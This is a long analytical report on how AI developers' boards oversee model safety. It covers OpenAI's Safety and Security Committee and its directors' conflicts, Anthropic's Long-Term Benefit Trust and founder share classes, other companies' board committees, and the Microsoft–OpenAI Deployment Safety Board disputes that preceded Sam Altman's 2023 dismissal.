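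OpenAI has since held back at least one more model. In September 2026 it announced that it had chosen not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. OpenAI presented this as the company's choice, which leaves open whether the SSC had asked for it. If management made the decision unprompted, the system worked well, but the episode provides no new evidence about the committee.

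### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He has an unusually strong background in the risks the committee oversees. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with the same aim. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of the OpenAI company, so he can hear its discussions but owes no duty to its investors.

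Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He stressed that these numbers were his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level, and he said developers should slow down where necessary. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

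His appointment gives the committee a second member who can question a technical report in detail. This should make it harder for a weak safety case to pass, at least on alignment, the subject he knows best. But he has only one vote and is a part-time director. The Foundation said its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests frontier models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This probably restricts only his government work, not his work for the SSC, because he would have nothing to do on the committee if he had to stay out of OpenAI's affairs there too.

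The recusals address the most obvious conflict, that he might test a model for the government and then approve it for OpenAI, or evaluate a competitor's model. Their disadvantage for the public is that the agency loses one of its most experienced people for the work that made him useful.

### Did OpenAI meet the deadline for a second director?

Under the agreements, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director who, like the SSC's chair, served only on the nonprofit's board. At the start of September, it had not named one. It had appointed two new directors in July, but both also joined the company's board.

 

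The new directors were David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their arrival to a possible stock market debut in 2027.

Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges that the deadline was met, "but just barely", and suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) noted that he joined while OpenAI was under renewed scrutiny over its safety procedures. Timing that helps the company's image does not make him a worse director.

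The California text requires that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer would not count, and an existing director would have had to leave the company's board. The Delaware summary does not use the word "current" and requires two nonprofit-only directors within a year. The looser reading of the California text, under which a newcomer would count, seems more likely, and even the *Report Card* accepts it.

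### Nine people on both boards

Meeting the deadline did little to separate the two boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, all except Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The Foundation's main power over the company is to appoint and remove that board's members, so these nine directors would mostly be making decisions about their own seats.

The coalition Not For Private Gain argued in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors came to put the company first. It doubted that even conscientious people could keep the two roles apart. A director might vote on the SSC to delay a model for the sake of the mission, then attend a company board meeting about the resulting loss of revenue. Other stockholders add some pressure because they can remove up to a third of the company's directors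 in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote.

The overlap has a reasonable defence. Directors must follow the mission on safety and security on both boards, so their duties should not conflict where the danger is greatest. Shared directors also know the business well, whereas a separate nonprofit board might learn of a problem late. But this defence works only if everyone agrees which decisions concern safety. A launch date or a computing budget can greatly affect safety while looking like an ordinary business decision.

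OpenAI's formal answer to the problem is to require directors who serve on both boards to take an annual course on their duties to each. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer teach the course. The Foundation also argues that its talks with the attorneys general strengthened its governance.

Taylor praised Vélez and Vince for using technology to widen access to financial services and said their experience would help OpenAI serve more people and businesses. The Taiwanese report *OpenAI 董事會迎金融界雙雄 強化 AI 應用與治理* (康, 2026) adds that both have led charitable work, which would benefit the Foundation, and that Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. These are good reasons to want them as directors, but they do not explain why both needed to sit on both boards.

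### Directors with business ties

Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy OpenAI's services. Taylor heads Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo heads Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

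The agreements require most of the company's directors to be independent. The company easily meets this requirement if only employees are ruled out, since Altman is the only one of the nine directors who works for OpenAI. If all six ties counted against independence, only three directors would qualify. The agreements leave that judgement to the company's board, so the directors in effect decide whether their own interests are a problem. The board treats at least some of the directors with ties as independent.

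Of the four SSC members whom OpenAI named in September 2024, only D'Angelo is on the list. The *Report Card* adds that he held shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreements. A stake in a customer or supplier could make a director reluctant to delay a model, but none of these sources shows that such a stake has changed a committee decision.

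The Foundation has a financial interest in the company. After the restructuring it held a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the company's shares rise in value at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The mission-only rule bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's, in safety decisions. But a director could still reason that making the Foundation richer serves the mission because it would then do more good.

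### Who does the committee's work?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September.

Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial did not reassure the critics. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt the company's releases, but the question was about research, so he was not necessarily dismissing the SSC.

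OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee benefits from regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. The agreements require the company to lend the nonprofit whatever employees and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

This clause is generous, and the SSC could use it to obtain permanent staff. But the *Report Card* overstates it by claiming that the Foundation must staff the committee properly. The duty belongs to the company and applies only when the nonprofit needs something, so if the committee never asks, it may get nothing without anyone breaking the agreement.

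Borrowed employees would also depend on the company for their careers while helping the SSC to criticise it, and money cannot fix that. A few analysts on the Foundation's payroll, with access to the models and test results, could check a safety report before the directors read it. Without them, the committee relies largely on the people whose work it is judging, and Kolter and Christiano have to do most of the technical questioning themselves.

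### The missing mission report

The agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which might settle some of these questions. Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December. The requirement does not name a date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it is not yet late, though that argument gets weaker every month.

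California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the company's testing of dangerous models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Not For Private Gain calls for the mission report to explain when the SSC has delayed a release, how it learned of safety incidents and how many people support its work. The agreement requires none of this. The company writes the report and could fill it with grants and medical research without mentioning the committee.

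## How do the boards of other developers oversee safety?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors, who could stop a model release, but the Trust cannot stop one itself. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release but does not choose the company's directors. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, rely on more conventional boards and have disclosed much less about what those boards would do with a dangerous model.

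### How the Trust elects directors

The Trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. The existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when announcing an appointment. This keeps investors out of the choice, but the company helps choose the people who are supposed to check it, and it is unclear how much influence it has.

Four of the five seats were filled in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

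In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi says the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems right, as none of the four trustees became known for AI safety research. This may not matter much for choosing directors, but the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. A technical specialist would be useful for that work.

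The trustees elect directors through a special class of stock, Class T. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter to create this class when it closed its Series C funding round. The Trust now owns the only Class T share, which has no economic value and generally carries no vote except on the directors the Trust elects. The number of those directors was to increase gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

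By October 2026 the Trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three serving directors in those seats: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Liddell's place on the list is an inference, because Anthropic did not announce who had chosen him. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth seat in May, and the trustees had not yet replaced him.

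The vacancy meant that directors chosen by the Trust no longer held a majority on the board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three over whether to withhold a model that Dario Amodei wanted to release, he could have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented that possibility by filling the seat, though they may have had good reasons for taking their time.

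### The seventh seat and the founders' share

Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, describes a different arrangement in its offering documents. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who will form a majority of the board. "Generally" seems to cover an important exception.

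According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors by itself and other stockholders elect three more. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, to appoint or remove that person. thezvi describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest.

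If this account is correct, the Trust can be sure of only three of the board's other six seats, and it needs the founders' cooperation to get a majority. The board's nominating committee can limit the Trust's control. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee.

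The founders also have a special share, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, and each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the public stockholders' votes.

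The founders' financial stake is much smaller than their voting power. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that 847 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which would put their combined stake at roughly 10 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce the combined stake to about 2 percent without affecting their votes.

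The Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so investors will take longer to replace the directors they elect. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so its influence should grow as the founders leave.

### Can stockholders overrule the Trust?

Before the public offering, the post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked.

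The suspicion has a basis in Anthropic's own description. A "failsafe" lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' agreement, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust gains more seats. Anthropic argues that the Trust is an experiment and that, without the failsafe, a badly designed Trust could be impossible to repair.

A simple majority of stockholders cannot override the Trust, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it. How much the supermajority requirement protects the Trust depends on the size of the majority required and on who holds the shares that count towards it. In the pre-listing charter, loops found no clause that would let stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes. The override provision was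 therefore presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Nor had it published a separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the Trust can appoint. loops urged the company to release both, and thought the public offering might lead to their publication.

According to thezvi's reading of the offering documents, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which votes only on certain special matters. He says each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

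This arrangement has advantages over a vote of all stockholders. A hostile investor cannot buy control of the Trust, and the employees with the most votes are those who have promised to give the most away. Its weakness is that everyone who can overrule the Trust works at the company the Trust exists to check. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, which helped bring him back. In a similar dispute, Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and also vote formally to overrule the Trust.

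### What the trustees could do about a dangerous model

Anthropic's trustees would have to know about a planned model release before they could act on a belief that it was unsafe. The company must give the Trust advance notice of certain actions, and loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. An ordinary release to customers is not obviously in the same category. Under the 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), management told the Trust about its decisions on models but did not need the Trust's consent.

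The trustees could then advise management to wait, or ask the directors to order a delay. If both refused, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected. The new directors would still need a majority to act, and whether they had one could depend on the disputed seventh seat.

The threat of removal might work faster than removal itself, since directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to listen to the trustees. But it does not apply to Dario or Daniela Amodei, who do not owe their seats to the Trust. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point, according to HeadTopics.

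The board also has a safety and risk committee, which is better placed to deal with a particular model. In October its members were Narasimhan, who holds a Trust seat, and Liddell, who also holds one if loops is right. Both have run large organisations, and Narasimhan's company must prove its drugs are safe before selling them. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has two. Most importantly, published accounts do not make clear whether the committee can delay a release or only review the risks.

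In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at the expense of near-term shareholder value, as NDTV Profit notes. The warning protects the company from complaints if it puts safety first, but it does not oblige anyone to do so.

### Who approved the end of the pause commitment?

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not good enough for the model it was developing. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over its competitors. This was probably the most important safety decision that Anthropic's governance structure had faced, since the structure was designed to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure.

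Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, both co-founders, proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure, the proposal came from the people who ran the company, and the trustees could comment on it but had no vote.

The trustees' advice does not appear to be public, and nothing public suggests that they removed a director over the change. They may have objected unsuccessfully, or they may have agreed that the commitment should be dropped. The episode therefore does not show whether the Trust is too weak to protect a safety commitment.

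Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on, because they would then set the pace and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. thezvi finds the same position in the offering documents. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for others, but it will not slow frontier model development alone.

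The critics think the change makes the race worse. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that companies were retreating from their promise to release new systems only with sufficient safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they would stop development. The institute worries that such changes push other companies to lower their standards too (민, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*).

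Both sides are predicting how competitors would behave. If rivals would ignore a pause by Anthropic, the old commitment would have required a large sacrifice for little gain in safety. If they copy whichever standard the most cautious company sets, dropping the commitment could do harm well beyond Anthropic. There is little evidence either way, because no frontier developer has paused for long enough to show how the others would respond. But Anthropic gave up the commitment when competitors were close behind, and it was only useful if it held in that situation.

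*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post critical of Anthropic, found no clear procedure by which the company would decide to stop developing larger models. It called the Trust and the board weak and opaque, and suggested that fundraising and competition mattered more than formal safety rules. That suggestion is hard to test from outside, but the complaint about procedure is fair, because a board is much less likely to order a pause if nobody has decided beforehand what would justify one.

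Amodei made a new promise on the day of the stock market listing. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he said, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will remain under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

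Taken literally, the chief executive's statement goes further than the RSP, because it makes no exception for a close race. It may be sincere, and breaking it would embarrass him. But he could abandon it without asking the board, whereas a change to the RSP at least had to go through the directors.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX

The boards of the larger companies deal with AI safety alongside many other risks. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, agreed in 2025 to create a board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit, which was about competition law rather than AI safety. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework gives no board committee a vote on individual models.

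Microsoft assigns oversight of responsible AI to its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The committee can question management about its policies, but executives decide on deployment. Meta's Audit & Risk Oversight Committee reviews the company's major risks, but managers decide on releases there too.

Least is known about SpaceX. xAI's 2025 framework did not name a board committee to supervise its risk owners, and it is unclear which SpaceX directors, if any, review the safety of xAI's models.

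None of these four companies appears to have published a rule that lets a board committee hold back a model. Their boards could still hold one back, but a director would have to notice the danger, raise it and persuade a majority to intervene in what the company treats as an executive decision.

Founders control the votes at three of the four companies. Mark Zuckerberg has about three-fifths of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that SpaceX's public offering concentrated power in Elon Musk. No founder controls the votes at Microsoft, so a majority of its ordinary stockholders could replace the board.

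David Larcker, an emeritus professor at Stanford, calls the gap between a controlling owner's votes and financial stake an "ownership wedge". He argues in The Legal 500's *Corporate Control, Executive Incentives, And Board Oversight* (2026) that such control is neither good nor bad in itself. It can protect a company from short-term market pressure, but also makes it easier for the person in control to pursue private benefits at other owners' expense.

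A controlling founder could hold back a model for a year on safety grounds without fearing a stockholder revolt, but could also ignore a board committee's warning. Directors who insisted on the warning might lose their seats at the next election. A safety committee's influence in such a company therefore depends heavily on the founder's judgement.

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has enough votes to defeat any stockholder proposal he opposes, including one about safety. Activist stockholders tried for years to put children's safety before the company's annual meetings, and Meta resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times. The dispute was about social media, but the same stockholders would have no more power over a frontier model.

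Anthropic spreads founder control among seven people, so Amodei needs at least three of his co-founders to agree with him before he can use the Class F share. This is a check on a reckless chief executive, but it is less useful if all seven make the same mistake, which is quite possible for people who left OpenAI together in 2020 and have worked closely since.

### How outsiders grade the developers

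The Future of Life Institute compares developers in its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, released on 7 July, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. They used public information and companies' survey answers, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Governance and accountability was one of six categories, along with risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety and information sharing.

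Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Microsoft was not among the companies whose grades the press reported. Anthropic led in five of the six categories, and *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) mentions governance as one of the company's strengths. No company got an A in any category, including governance.

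Although Anthropic came first in the index, the panel criticised it for "questionable military engagements" and included it among the four developers that had weakened or dropped their red lines, the kind of commitment that the institute most wants companies to keep. The panel also judged all nine companies' efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey. Their grades partly reflect how little they disclose, so a low grade could mean that a company has no safety committee or that it keeps its committee private. Mistral objected that the index does not suit a company that releases models anyone can download and modify. The objection is reasonable for some safeguards, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But this also makes Mistral's decision to release a model more important.

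The institute has campaigned for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems, and its president, Max Tegmark, argues that voluntary promises are not enough. Using outside graders reduces the risk that these views bias the grades, though the institute still chooses the graders and the questions.

A more serious limitation for judging boards is that a panel working from documents and survey answers can credit a company for having a trust or a committee without knowing whether that body has ever changed a decision. OpenAI's committee has at least one public record that bears on this, because its chair testified about two formal requests for delay. No comparable record has emerged about Anthropic's safety and risk committee or the boards of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX.

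## What happened when developers shared a safety board with a partner?

Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft had already tested an early version on users in India without the board's clearance. Neither company is known to have penalised anyone for it. Two other disputes concern what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told directors and colleagues about the DSB. All three disputes added to the distrust that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss him in November 2023, after which Microsoft helped bring him back.

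### What the Deployment Safety Board reviewed

*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, gives the fullest official account of the DSB. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, before any regulator required this kind of review. They agreed that models above certain capability levels had to go to the DSB before their first release or "downstream deployment", which would include building a model into a Microsoft product.

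For each review, staff from both companies documented how their companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The DSB also looked at what the model could do. Microsoft then ran its own second review, testing the model inside the finished product, where engineers could add safeguards that the bare model lacked. Several frontier models had gone through the joint process by October 2023, but Microsoft names only GPT-4.

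The description omits most of what is needed to judge the board's power, including its members, its voting rule and any procedure for disagreements between the companies. It calls the process a "review" and doesn't say that a deployment had to wait for the DSB's consent. But people at both companies spoke of the board giving approval, and OpenAI's directors treated a missing approval as serious. The DSB therefore probably had a right of approval over both companies, at least on paper, but neither has published the text that would prove it.

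OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers little help, because the company was still drafting it in October 2023 and its later release procedure includes no partner.

The quality of the reviews is also hard to assess. According to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the Musk trial, Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, said in a sworn deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also said there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, so some of the sloppiness may have been due to the limits of safety testing at the time.

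It is unclear whether the DSB still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of new partnership terms covered ownership, cloud purchases and intellectual property but did not mention the board. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company screens its own most capable models for early signs of dangerous capabilities, which it could do with or without a joint board. Neither company appears to have announced that the DSB has ended. A private contract may still provide for it, or the companies may have stopped convening it. Until one of them confirms that the board still meets, outsiders should not count it among the checks on OpenAI's current models.

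### The India test

In 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model in its Bing search engine in India. The test became public in June 2024, when The New York Times reported the claims of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said Microsoft had not obtained approval from the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB). He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

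Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the test had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He soon withdrew the denial and said that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but approved them later. The New York Times reported this reversal almost two years before The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026, although Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the reversal after that investigation.

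Microsoft's admission makes this the best established of the three disputes, since the company had strong reason to deny the test if it could. The duty to seek clearance most naturally fell on Microsoft, which was putting the model in front of users. The Bing users were members of the public who did not know they were using an unreleased model. Microsoft could argue that a small trial is not a deployment, but it would have been strange for a safety board to adopt a rule that exempted trials like this one.

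At least some people at OpenAI knew about the test. According to Madhyamam's summary of their New Yorker reporting, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote that OpenAI had advised against it and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. The summary also claims that nobody told OpenAI's "leadership" about the test at the time. Both statements can be true only if "leadership" means the directors, or if the staff who gave the advice did not pass it on to their superiors.

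The directors found out about the test by accident, when Tasha McCauley, an independent director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, also reports that he failed to tell the board. It is unclear when Altman himself learned of the test, which affects how much he is to blame for not telling the board.

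The incident seems to have had few consequences. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that it was "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft launched its new Bing, based on GPT-4, in February 2023. The DSB's later approval of the test may have been correct on the merits, but it also gave Microsoft reason to think that if it skipped a review, it would only have to do the paperwork afterwards.

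The test may not have put anybody in much danger. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted at the trial that the model posed no major risk, according to CryptoRank. But she was concerned about the precedent and wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably", because a company that skips a review when little is at stake has no practice in holding one when the model is dangerous and a launch date is close.

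Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper for an Indian audience, includes a case study on the responsible development of the new Bing. It describes expert testing of GPT-4 from late summer 2022, then a limited preview in February 2023 that let Microsoft learn how people used the product before a broad release. The case study does not mention that some Indian users had already tried the product. The writers may not have known about this test, which would be a bad sign about how far news of it had spread inside Microsoft.

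### Three features of GPT-4

The second dispute is about what Altman told OpenAI's board. In the winter of 2022, he said that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to the summary of Hagey's book.

The New Yorker's account is similar. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's description, in which Toner asked for the documentation and found that the safety panel had not approved the most controversial features. Toner may be the main source for both accounts, so they perhaps support each other less than they seem to. The paperwork would settle the matter, but it is not public.

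OpenAI needed the approvals here because it was developing the features. Altman had either misread the state of the reviews or misled the directors. An honest mistake is quite possible, since someone at a busy company with several features under discussion could easily confuse a feature the DSB had discussed with one it had approved. But a chief executive should check before reporting to directors on exactly this point, and both errors overstated what the DSB had approved.

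The directors appear to have received no regular reports from the DSB, so they depended on Altman for information about its decisions. Toner found the discrepancy only because she asked for documents. She said on a 2024 podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working. He stayed in his job for almost a year after the winter meeting, and nobody has described the board taking any formal action over the three features at the time.

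### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The sworn evidence is stronger for the dispute over this model than for the other two, but it covers a narrower point than some reports suggest.

In a video deposition that the court played in May 2026, Mira Murati said that while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her the company's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, The New Yorker identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, and Jason Kwon headed the legal department.

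Several reports of the trial call the body an "internal safety board". This was almost certainly the DSB, because OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group did not exist until the company adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after the model's announcement.

McCauley also testified about GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sarkari Forms, she said Altman had wrongly cited legal advice that the model needed no review "before its launch in India". This account seems to combine two episodes, because the India test took place in 2022 with an early version of the original GPT-4. Whether McCauley or the reporter made the mistake, her testimony adds little evidence about what Altman told Murati, since McCauley would have heard about it from someone else.

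Murati's evidence is that Altman made a false statement about legal advice, but it does not show that the model went out unreviewed. Elon Musk's lawyers made that claim in questions to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer had to assume the claim was true, and he said that, if so, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the court report in Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, but few governance specialists would disagree with him on this point.

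The exchange also shows how a review can lapse without anyone deciding to cancel it. OpenAI had to submit the model, but the chief executive told the person preparing the release that the lawyers saw no need. Most employees would have accepted that answer because they had reason to think someone else had settled the question, a small example of the problem of many hands. Murati was senior enough to doubt it, and the directors learned of her wider complaints about Altman before they dismissed him.

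The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the jury's verdict for the company does not show whom the jurors believed about the DSB.

### How far this explains Altman's dismissal

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, and many people assumed they had discovered something alarming about a new model.

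Later evidence suggests that trust had eroded over a long time. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who voted for the dismissal, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which included complaints from senior executives, lies and resistance to oversight. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the India test among the red flags that led to the decision.

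The directors also had grievances unrelated to the DSB. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" when OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). McCauley said that after Toner published a paper implicitly criticising OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

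OpenAI's later leadership used this mixture to play down the safety issue. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. The firm found that trust had broken down and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. As Tech Brew notes, the investigation produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm dealt with the missing approvals.

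Both accounts can be true. The directors probably did not think GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo was about to cause a disaster. But part-time directors with no staff of their own rely on the chief executive to tell them whether safety reviews have taken place, and if they cannot believe the answer, they lose much of their ability to oversee safety. The DSB was also one of the few places where Altman's statements left a record that somebody could check, which may explain why the directors cited it so often in their complaints even though the incidents did no known harm.

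Sutskever set out his case against Altman in a long memo for the independent directors and testified that much of the supporting material came from Murati, so some of the evidence has the same source. Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Her account of the safety board is more credible because she was not trying to remove him. Her position also suggests that someone who knew most of the facts did not think they called for his dismissal, at least in the way the board did it.

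### Microsoft's part in his return

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. It could not overturn the decision, but it had a strong bargaining position afterward because it had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly offered to hire Altman and any staff who left with him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had the money and computers to take them on. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

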